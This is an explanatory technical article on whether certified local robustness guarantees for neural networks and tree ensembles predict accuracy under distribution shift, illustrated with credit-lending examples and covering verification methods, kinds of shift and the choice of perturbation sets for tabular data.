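# Whether certified local robustness guarantees predict accuracy under distribution shift

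## What does a local robustness certificate promise, and what is distribution shift?

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's decision on a particular input stays the same under every sufficiently small change to that input. Interest in such proofs grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. Distribution shift is a change in the population to which people apply a model. For example, a lender faces distribution shift if it trains a model on borrowers from a boom and uses it in a recession, even if every application form is accurate.

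Engineers use the word "robustness" both for what a local certificate guarantees and for accuracy under distribution shift, so a bank that buys a "certifiably robust" credit model might expect it to stay accurate in a downturn. Whether that expectation is justified depends on what the proof covers.

### A loan model and its certificate

Lenders work mostly with tabular data, with one row per applicant and one column per feature, such as income or the number of late payments. A credit model turns a row $x$ into a score $s(x)$, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision $F(x)$ to approve or decline. An approval is in effect a prediction that the borrower will repay. Months or years later the lender learns the label $y$, whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, and can check the prediction against it.

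In a deliberately simple example, an applicant's score starts at 100 and loses one point for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio and half a point for each percentage point of credit-card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use). The lender approves at 50 or above. An applicant with a ratio of 30% and utilisation of 20% scores 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. If each figure may be off by up to 5 percentage points, the worst case is 35% and 25%, because the score falls as either figure rises. The score is then 52.5, which is still an approval, so this calculation is a certificate that no error within the limit would change the decision.

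The perturbation set is the set of all changed rows that the proof covers. For a radius $r$ it is usually

$$B_r(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le r\},$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The example used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest change in any single feature, and under it the approval survives changes of up to 6.67 points. The $\ell_1$ norm adds the changes together, and under that rule the same approval survives a total change of 10 points. A radius without its norm and its units therefore means very little.

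Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the standard definition, under which $F$ is locally robust at $x$ if $F(x')=F(x)$ for every $x'$ in the perturbation set. The worst case for neural networks and tree ensembles (models that add up or vote over many decision trees) is harder to find than the one above, so a separate program, the verifier, searches for a proof. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input when some change within the perturbation set could alter the model's decision. A sound verifier can still fail to certify a stable decision because its method is too coarse or it runs out of time. Some methods rely on random sampling, and their certificates hold only with a stated probability, usually 99.9% or higher.

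### Stable, correct and accurate

Suppose the applicant above gets the loan and defaults within the year. The decision was a mistake, but the certificate was still correct, because the arithmetic proved only that the decision was stable.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision, and point out that the decision itself may be wrong. In their extreme case, a classifier gives the same output for every input, so every point has a certificate even though accuracy is low. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, make the same point with a classifier that always answers "dogs".

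In lending, a model that gives every applicant the same answer can look accurate. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, used public data from the online lender LendingClub, where 15.6% of the loans issued in 2013 ended in default. A model that approved all of them would have been right on the other 84.4%, and every decision would carry a certificate at every radius, but the model would be useless. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that a model has to be constant in this way to be stable at every conceivable input. Any model that approves some rows and declines others has a boundary between them, and the rows next to the boundary are unstable.

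The lender wants correct predictions, but verification proves stability instead because stability can be defined mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021) argues in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it. Creditworthiness is even harder to define, since the label depends on what happens to the borrower after the decision.

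Certified accuracy brings correctness back in by counting. On a test set of $n$ labelled cases,

$$\text{certified accuracy}(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i)=y_i \text{ and the verifier certifies } x_i \text{ at radius } r\big].$$

Mangal and colleagues call this quantity verified robust accuracy. A closely related term, astuteness, is the share of cases on which a model is both correct and stable, whether or not a verifier can prove it. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) notes that astuteness at radius 0 is plain accuracy. Astuteness cannot rise as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does.

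The share of all cases that are both certified and correct is easy to confuse with the share of certified cases that are correct. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports both for models that predict an angle. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, 95% of all cases were certified and correct with the paper's proposed method, compared with 39% and 2% for two other methods. Among certified cases, nearly every prediction was correct for all three methods, so a vendor could truthfully advertise near-perfect accuracy on certified cases for a system that certifies almost no cases.

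The labels also fix the reach of the number. A lender can compute a certificate for a new applicant on the spot, because the proof needs only the model and the row. Certified accuracy needs outcomes, so it always describes a sample of past cases. The lender's real interest is accuracy on a population $P$,

$$\text{Acc}(F,P)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[F(x)=y],$$

and this depends on which applicants turn up and what becomes of them. Zhao and colleagues build that dependence into their measure of reliability, in which each possible error counts in proportion to how often the input occurs in use. A test set from the 2013 borrowers estimates the accuracy for borrowers like those of 2013.

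Stability can even be a fault if the perturbation set is so large that the right answer changes inside it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that radius until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human reading on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The researchers designed these images to make the classifier fail, so the 12% doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary digits, but it does show that a certificate can guarantee a prediction that is wrong for the altered image. A lender would have the same problem if the radius were wide enough to turn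 an applicant with no missed payments into one with several.

### Proofs and failed attacks

Most published claims of robustness rest on attacks. An attack searches the perturbation set for a change that flips the decision, and the tester reports the share of cases that the model got right and the attack failed to flip. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, because a better search may find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore always at least as high as certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states for AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. The true share of cases that are both correct and stable lies between the two.

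How far apart they can be depends on how the model is trained. Adversarial training teaches the model to correctly classify inputs that an attack has altered. Certified training minimises a bound on the worst-case error, or a close substitute for one, so that a verifier can certify more inputs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the two approaches on image networks of the same design. The rows below compare PGD, a standard form of adversarial training, with MTL-IBP, one of the strongest certified methods in the paper. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 a set of small photographs.

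| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial (PGD) | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified (MTL-IBP) | 99.18% | 98.44% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The zeros mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the adversarially trained networks could be either fragile or just hard to analyse. But for the certified MNIST network, the true figure lies in a range less than a tenth of a percentage point wide.

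On CIFAR-10, the certified network's ordinary accuracy is about ten points lower than the adversarially trained network's, and more than twelve points lower than the 91.27% that Mao and colleagues report for standard training. Under a shift, the certified network would have to lose about ten points less than the adversarially trained one just to match its accuracy.

### Three ways a population can change

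A population of loans is a joint distribution of rows $x$ and outcomes $y$. One can factor it as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, the mix of applicants times the chance of each outcome for a given applicant, or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. The usual names for kinds of shift indicate which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A lender that starts taking applications through a new channel, such as car dealers, will get more young applicants with short credit histories, even if each type of applicant is as risky as before. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) discusses such changes of product and channel. A scorecard's measured performance can drop because the new applicants are harder to tell apart, or because the training data included few applicants like them.

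Label shift means that the frequency of outcomes $P(y)$ changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome, $P(x\mid y)$, stay the same. LendingClub's default rate rose from 15.6% for 2013 loans to 23.3% for 2016 loans. If this were pure label shift, Bayes' rule would multiply every applicant's odds of default by about 1.64. A 10% risk would become 15%, and the ranking of applicants would not change. Shoeibi and colleagues' findings fit label shift fairly well. Their models from 2013 still ranked 2016 borrowers about as well as before, and one uniform correction to the predicted log-odds removed most of the error in the probabilities. They add that the data cannot identify the cause.

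Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the chance of an outcome given the same inputs. Two applicants, one in a boom and one in a recession, may have identical rows, but the second works for a firm that is about to lay off staff, and no column records this. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), missing variables and hidden common causes make such shifts prevalent in tabular data, whereas in image recognition the dominant change is in the inputs. (Strictly, label shift alters $P(y\mid x)$ too. But it moves everybody's odds by one factor, while concept shift in general can reorder applicants.)

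Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost every real case is an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift. Within 2013 alone, LendingClub's credit-card loans had a different mix of borrowers from its debt-consolidation loans and a lower default rate (13.2% versus 16.4%).

The shift gap is in-distribution accuracy, measured on new cases from the training population, minus out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on cases from the shifted population. Gardner and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so they report losses as negative numbers. In their benchmark of fifteen tabular tasks, well-tuned tree ensembles lost 22.58 percentage points of accuracy when predicting repayment of home-equity credit lines for borrowers at a different level of estimated risk, but only 1.25 points when predicting income in a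 different region. They included only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so one cannot tell from their benchmark how often a shift reduces accuracy.

### The logical and the statistical question

The link between certificates and shift can be a matter of implication or of correlation.

Logically, a certificate implies nothing about accuracy after a shift if any kind of shift is allowed. The model that approves everyone has certificates of unlimited radius, yet its accuracy would have fallen from 84.4% on the loans of 2013 to 76.7% on those of 2016, a shift gap of 7.7 points. Concept shift shows why this can happen. If the outcomes change but the rows do not, every decision stays the same and every certificate remains valid, while accuracy can fall by any amount, depending on which outcomes change.

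A local robustness certificate guarantees accuracy under distribution shift only with extra assumptions. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy in the shifted population if every input moves by no more than the certified radius and the true labels stay the same. A recession can move inputs further than that. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that certificates with one fixed limit per input do not extend to shifts in which some inputs move much further than others. They instead bound the average movement (the Wasserstein distance).

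The statistical form of the question is whether, among many models for the same task, those with better certificates tend to be more accurate after a shift. This tendency could exist even if a certificate does not logically imply accuracy after a shift. Some researchers expect it. Mangal and colleagues list out-of-distribution robustness among the side benefits of robustness to small changes, and Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training has the potential to improve accuracy on shifted data.

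One way to test whether certificates predict accuracy under distribution shift is to train many models, plot their certified accuracy at one fixed radius against their out-of-distribution accuracy, and check whether the two rise together. Gardner and colleagues drew a similar plot for 19 types of model, using ordinary in-distribution accuracy instead of certified accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.81. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, so it tends to rise with ordinary accuracy and could track out-of-distribution accuracy for that reason alone. A fair comparison would test whether, among models with equal in-distribution accuracy, those with higher certified accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

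## How is a certificate computed for a neural network or a tree ensemble?

If a lender approves every applicant whose score is above a cut-off $c$, an approval at $x$ has a certificate when the lowest score in the perturbation set,

$$m(x)=\min_{x'\in B_r(x)} s(x'),$$

is still above $c$. (For a declined applicant, the highest score matters instead.) For the linear loan score above, the worst case was always a rise in both figures, but in a network or a tree ensemble it can lie anywhere among the set's infinitely many rows. A verifier therefore computes either $m(x)$ itself or a number that is provably no higher.

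### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the method for neural networks that requires the least computation. It replaces every value the network computes with a range that must contain it, and works out the ranges layer by layer.

Suppose a lender uses a small network with two features, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its hidden units are $h_1=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\text{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. The score is $h_1-0.25\,h_2$, and the lender approves if it is positive. An applicant at (0.6, 0.2) has hidden values of 0.4 and 0.8 and a score of 0.2. Suppose also that each feature may be off by up to 0.09.

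1. Income lies between 0.51 and 0.69, and debt between 0.11 and 0.29.
2. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is smallest when income is lowest and debt highest, so it lies between 0.22 and 0.58. The sum lies between 0.62 and 0.98.
3. Both ranges are positive, so relu doesn't change them.
4. The score is lowest when $h_1$ is at its minimum and $h_2$ at its maximum, which gives 0.22 − 0.25 × 0.98 = −0.025.

The bound is negative, so the method gives no certificate, even though the approval is stable. Since both hidden units stay positive, the score equals $0.75x_1-1.25x_2$ throughout the perturbation set, and its true minimum is 0.02, at an income of 0.51 and a debt of 0.29. The interval bound is too low because the last step of the calculation combined the $h_1$ of an applicant with an income of 0.51 with the $h_2$ of an applicant with an income of 0.69.

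Interval bounds are sound, because the ranges can be too wide but never too narrow. They are also incomplete, so they fail to certify some stable decisions. Here they certify the approval at any radius below 0.08, while the true limit is 0.1. At a radius of 0.09, this applicant would count against the model's certified accuracy even though the approval is stable.

Interval bound propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice, so engineers can repeat it at every step of training. The "IBP" in MTL-IBP, the certified training method in Mao and colleagues' comparison, stands for interval bound propagation.

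### Lipschitz margins, relaxations and exact solvers

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the input, in whichever norm defines the radius. Every input within distance $r$ of $x$ then has a score of at least $s(x)-Lr$, so an approval has a certificate at every radius

$$r<\frac{s(x)-c}{L}.$$

The numerator is the margin, the distance between the score and the cut-off. The lender computes $L$ once for the whole model, and each certificate then takes only a subtraction and a division.

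Finding a small $L$ is difficult. A common shortcut multiplies the limits of the separate layers. In the example, a change of one unit in each feature can move a hidden unit by at most 2, and a change of one unit in each hidden unit can move the score by at most 1.25. The product is 2.5, so the certified radius is 0.2/2.5 = 0.08, the same as with intervals. The smallest valid constant is 2, which gives the true limit of 0.1, but the smallest constant is hard to find for a large network. Even that constant reflects the steepest part of the model, which may be far from the applicant.

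Linear relaxations are tighter. They bound each hidden unit by straight-line functions of the inputs instead of by fixed numbers, so that the two appearances of income in the example can partly cancel. The lower bound is then exactly 0.02. Errors come back when a unit's input $z$ can be either negative or positive, because relu has a kink at zero. If $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the usual upper line is

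$$\text{relu}(z)\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

At a radius of 0.25, $x_1-x_2$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.9. At $z=0$, the line gives 0.09, but the true output is 0. Such errors build up over many layers. Tracing the lines back to the inputs also takes more computation than passing intervals forward.

An exact solver removes the errors by splitting the problem at the kinks. It treats each undecided unit as either off or on and solves a linear problem for each combination. Thirty undecided units allow more than a billion combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them early. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recall in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that exact verification is NP-complete for both neural networks and tree ensembles, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. In practice, a time limit makes an exact solver incomplete, as happened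 with the adversarially trained networks in Mao and colleagues' tests.

### One tree

Tree ensembles need their own methods. They have no ReLU units to relax, and their score jumps at every split, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. But a tree has only finitely many outputs, which makes exact answers more attainable.

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box, the set of rows that reach that leaf. Suppose a tree declines applicants with a debt-to-income ratio above 40%, declines those with a lower ratio but card utilisation above 70%, and approves the rest. An applicant with a ratio of 30% and utilisation of 20% is in the approval box. The first decline box is 10 percentage points away and the second is 50 points away, so the applicant is still approved if each feature changes by up to 10 points.

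Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, turn this into an algorithm. It walks down the tree, narrows one side of the box at each split, measures the distance from the applicant to every leaf with a different decision, and returns the smallest distance. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the tree, and the answer is exact. Wang and colleagues show that the same procedure works for every $\ell_p$ norm, because the nearest point of a box is easy to find under each.

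### Many trees

The trees in an ensemble share the same inputs. Suppose one tree adds 3 to the score if the debt-to-income ratio is at most 35% and subtracts 2 otherwise, and another adds 3 if the ratio is above 25% and subtracts 2 otherwise. An applicant at 30% scores 6. If the ratio may be off by 10 percentage points, each tree can output −2, and adding these two worst cases gives −4. But no ratio is both above 35% and at most 25%, so the true minimum is 1 and the score stays positive. Adding up each tree's worst leaf can therefore give a bound that is too low, for the same reason that interval propagation did.

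Chen and colleagues express the missing constraint as a graph. Each node is a leaf that the applicant could reach within the radius, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. They prove that if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a point. A combination of one leaf from each tree is therefore possible exactly when every pair of its leaves is joined by an edge. Such a set of leaves is called a clique. In the example there are four leaves and three cliques, with totals of 6, 1 and 1. Exact verification searches all the largest cliques for one whose total would change the decision.

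With $K$ trees, at most $n$ leaves per tree and $d$ features, the search takes at most on the order of $\min\{n^K,(2Kn)^d\}$ steps. This bound is polynomial if the number of features is fixed and small, but for 100 trees with 8 leaves each and 20 features, it is about $10^{64}$.

As a compromise for larger models, the paper divides the trees into groups of two to four, finds the cliques within each group, and adds up the groups' worst totals. The sum is a sound bound because it can err only by being too pessimistic. Merging groups tightens the bound, and a user can stop merging at any level. The method also accepts boxes of any shape, so a lender could allow a different error for each feature, or let one feature vary freely and fix the rest.

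The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ radii for ordinary gradient-boosted models, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The exact figures come from mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Time per case | Certified radius (grouping method) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
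| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.39 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47.2 s | 0.0005 | 0.404 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |

The grouping method's radii are between 1% and 34% smaller than the exact ones on these datasets, and on the physics data the method is about 3,000 times faster. The radii are often tiny. If incomes in a loan table ran from 0 to $200,000, a radius of 0.0028 would cover an error of up to $560. Robust training, which chooses splits by their worst-case performance, raised the exact average radius to 0.112 on the diabetes data and to 0.0084 on the physics data.

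### Trees as logical formulas

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced VERIGB, a tool that uses an SMT solver. Such a solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. VERIGB encodes each leaf as the conditions on the path to it, together with the leaf's output. It encodes a tree as the statement that one of its leaves applies, and the ensemble as the statement that all the tree statements hold and the score is the sum of the trees' outputs. It then adds the condition that the input lies within the radius and the decision differs from the one for the original input. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists certifies the decision. To save time, VERIGB first deletes every leaf that is too far away to reach within the radius.

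One test of VERIGB used models that predicted house prices in King County, Washington. The tool checked whether errors within a radius of 160 square feet in each of six floor-area features could change a prediction by more than $100,000. With a limit of ten minutes per house, it reached an answer for all 200 houses on every model with fewer than 500 trees, and for 84% of them on models with 500 trees.

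Depth was a bigger obstacle in classifying handwritten digits. The table shows results for trees of depth 10, at a radius of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Trees | Accuracy | Certified | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The largest of the three models has the smallest share of certified images but also the fewest counterexamples, and its true share of stable decisions could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. A study that related certified shares like these to accuracy after a shift would partly measure how hard each model is to verify.

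Some differences between models are real, though. Among models with about 96% accuracy, VERIGB certified 53% of images for one with 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for one with 18 trees of depth 20, and the second had no timeouts. Einziger and colleagues note that shallow trees also overfit less, and suspect that robustness and good generalisation are linked. They leave testing this to later work, and the suggested link concerns new cases from the same population rather than a shifted one.

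### Trees built for verification

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires a "large spread", meaning that whenever two trees split on the same feature, their thresholds must be more than twice the radius apart. A change within the radius can then cross that feature's thresholds in at most one tree. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a single perturbation can therefore send every tree to its worst reachable leaf, so adding up those leaves gives the exact answer in time linear in the ensemble's size. The two trees in the example above have thresholds 10 points apart, so they would qualify only for radii below 5 points.

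On the web-spam data, large-spread models matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary boosted models under the $\ell_\infty$ condition. At a radius of 0.0008, the new tool took 4 seconds for 500 cases, while SILVA, an existing exact verifier, took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On digits, SILVA was as fast as the new tool, which shows that a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy for a particular model.

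These experiments used 254 features for web spam and 784 for images, whereas a credit table may have only 20. If features run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.05, at most ten trees can split on any one feature. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many features change, and each changed feature can take any value. Under this norm, no two trees can share a feature, so a table with 20 columns allows at most 20 trees. The loss of accuracy, which was small in the paper, may therefore be larger in lending.

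### Which norms make the problem hard

The norm determines whether features share a limit on how much they can change. Under $\ell_\infty$, each feature may change by up to the radius, regardless of the others. Under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$, a larger change in one feature leaves less room for the others, so the attacker has to choose which features to change. This is the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use it to prove that verification is NP-complete for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. In their proof, each item becomes a feature, its weight becomes the amount of the shared limit used by crossing the threshold, and its value becomes the resulting drop in score.

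The table combines their results with those of Calzavara and colleagues.

| Model | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread boosted trees | linear | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The $\ell_0$ case is easy for stumps because the verifier can compute the most that each feature can lower the score, sort these losses and add up the largest.

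Dynamic programming is a well-known practical way to solve knapsack problems. It builds up the best result for every possible budget one item at a time. Wang and colleagues adapt it by rounding distances to a grid, always in the cautious direction, so that the certificates stay sound. On breast-cancer and diabetes data, with 20 stumps per model, the rounded method gave the same error rates as the exact solver and was 40 to 120 times faster. Calzavara and colleagues use a similar method for large-spread ensembles. Its running time depends on the sizes of the budget and the model, and in their tests it took seconds.

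For the same stump models, a certificate in one norm implied little about robustness in another. The models were trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, but when a single feature could take any value, only 4.4% of the breast-cancer cases and none of the diabetes cases were both correct and stable. The $\ell_0$ check is exact, so a loose bound cannot explain these figures.

### Randomized smoothing

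Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the model. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the share of noisy copies that get this answer is $p>\tfrac12$, the new classifier's decision is stable within a radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\ \text{ in } \ell_2,\qquad R=2\lambda\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\ \text{ in } \ell_1.$$

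The first formula is for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The second is for uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Both formulas hold because a small change to the input shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The distributions of copies before and after the shift mostly overlap, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the $\ell_2$ radius for Gaussian noise is 0.32.

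The method works for any classifier, but $p$ usually has to be estimated by sampling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues report in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* that this typically takes 100,000 noisy copies per case, with a confidence of 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100 copies are sampled and all agree, then at that confidence $p$ can only be said to be at least 0.933, which gives a radius of $1.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to $3.8\sigma$. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so a lender that wants the guarantee has to use that version for its decisions.

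For ensembles of stumps, Horváth and colleagues compute $p$ without sampling. They group the stumps by feature, so each feature contributes a step function of its own value. If the noise on each feature is independent, these contributions are also independent, and the normal distribution gives the probability of each step. Dynamic programming then adds one feature at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible total.

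Suppose an ensemble has three stumps on three different features, each stump votes for or against approval, and approval needs at least two votes. Under noise with $\sigma=5$ percentage points, the stumps vote for approval with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. After the first two stumps, the probabilities of zero, one and two votes for approval are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. After the third, the probability of at least two is 0.954, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is 5 × 1.685, or about 8.4 percentage points.

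In a real ensemble there would be too many possible totals to handle, so the method restricts the stumps' outputs to a grid of typically 100 values. It then evaluates the resulting model exactly, so the certificate holds with certainty. Certifying about 2,000 images of digits with more than 500 stumps took around 1.2 seconds. The method doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because when a tree splits on several features, their contributions depend on one another. The paper presents this as a minor limitation, on the grounds that deeper trees are more fragile under these norms. But a sum of stumps cannot represent interactions, such as high card utilisation being a bad sign only for people with a short credit history.

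### Certified accuracy on tabular data

Horváth and colleagues compared their smoothed stumps with the earlier models of Wang and colleagues. Certified accuracy rose from 64.2% to 83.9% on the breast-cancer data at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1.0, and from 68.2% to 72.1% on the diabetes data at a radius of 0.05. The diabetes percentages are consistent with a test set of 154 people, so the improvement on that dataset amounts to six people.

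They also tested the Adult census dataset, which is used to predict income, and a credit dataset. Both have numerical features, which may change within the $\ell_2$ radius, and categorical features, which stay fixed. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes.

| Dataset | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.5% | 73.9% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
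| Credit | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% | 53.4% |

A model that approves everyone would score 50% on this measure at every radius. The credit model scores only 3.4 points higher at a radius of 1.5, and the Adult model already scores below 50% at 1.0. If one categorical feature may also change, the credit model's score at radius 0 falls from 74.1% to 52.7%. Converting these radii into dollars or years requires knowing how each column was scaled.

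### The limits of scale

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, found that exact verification time for ordinary random forests still grew exponentially, or as a high power, in both the depth and the number of trees. They ran an exact MILP solver on forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, using data that included German credit applications, Adult and card-fraud records. They also estimated the radius at which about 10% of a forest's correct predictions become vulnerable. On those three datasets, this radius tended to shrink as trees got deeper, which agrees with the results from VERIGB.

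The same study compared several ways of training robust trees. Methods that were quick to train and gave good accuracy under attack typically produced models that were slow to verify. A lender that tunes a model for robustness has to repeat the verification for every candidate, so verification can take up most of the total time. Choosing the radius on a smaller forest may save time. Using a tenth of the trees made that search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster, but the depth had to stay close to that of the final model.

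Sound bounds like those of Chen and colleagues remain practical for ordinary boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees, where exact solvers time out. Neural networks are even harder to verify. Gerlach and colleagues regard exact verification as generally possible for tree models, though it takes a lot of computation, but not for state-of-the-art networks.

All these methods check one row at a time. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) assesses the whole model by estimating how many regions of the input space are sensitive, meaning that a change to chosen features, with everything else fixed, can move the score by more than a given amount. The regions are the finitely many boxes into which the trees' thresholds cut the input space, and the paper's tool, XCount, estimates the number of sensitive ones within a stated error and confidence. The paper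 reports that XCount ran about ten times as fast as other counting methods in tests on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6.

Such a count doesn't depend on a test set, so it also covers kinds of applicants the lender has not met yet. But it weights every box equally, whether thousands of borrowers fall into it or none, and a shift in the population changes how many borrowers fall into each box.

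## What counts as a small change to a row of tabular data?

Every certification method starts from a chosen perturbation set. For images, this choice causes little trouble. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* that limiting the size of the change keeps a picture looking the same to a person, so its true label should stay the same too, and that pixel values otherwise only need to stay between 0 and 1. All pixels also share one unit.

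The columns of a loan table have different units. Some hold only whole numbers or category names, and some are calculated from other columns. A norm ball around a row therefore contains many rows that could never describe an applicant, and it can leave out the errors that lenders see.

### One radius, several units

Engineers usually rescale the columns before they apply a norm, often by dividing each column by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is $40,000 for income and 0.8 for the number of missed payments. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 then lets income change by up to $4,000, which is a believable error on an application form. It also lets the number of missed payments change by up to 0.08, but that number can only change in whole steps. A certificate at this radius therefore covers realistic errors in income but no errors in the payment record. To include a single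 missed payment, the radius would have to be 1/0.8 = 1.25, and income could then change by up to $50,000.

Impossible rows can also prevent a verifier from certifying a robust prediction. Suppose a tree declines everyone with more than 0.5 missed payments, and the radius is 0.75. For an applicant with no missed payments, the perturbation set includes rows with 0.6 of a missed payment, so a verifier that treats the column as continuous will not certify the approval. But the nearest real row that the tree would decline has one missed payment, which is outside the radius. The verifier is still sound, but it certifies fewer applicants than it could.

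Min-max scaling maps the lowest value in each column to 0 and the highest to 1, so the same radius allows a different change in the original values. The table shows what a radius of 0.1 allows if the number of missed payments in the data ranges from 0 to 10.

| Scaling | Change in income | Change in missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | $4,000 | 0.08 |
| Min-max, incomes from 0 to $200,000 | $20,000 | 1 |
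| Min-max, after one applicant with $2 million joins the data | $200,000 | 1 |

Including a single rich applicant in the data used for scaling can make the permitted change in income ten times as large, even though the stated radius is still 0.1. If a lender refits the scaling on each year's applicants, certified accuracies from two years may refer to different perturbation sets.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on eleven tabular datasets, using min-max scaling and limits on the change ranging from 0.01 to 1. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1, an attack can turn any row into any other row within the range of the data, so only a constant model would be robust to a perfect attack.

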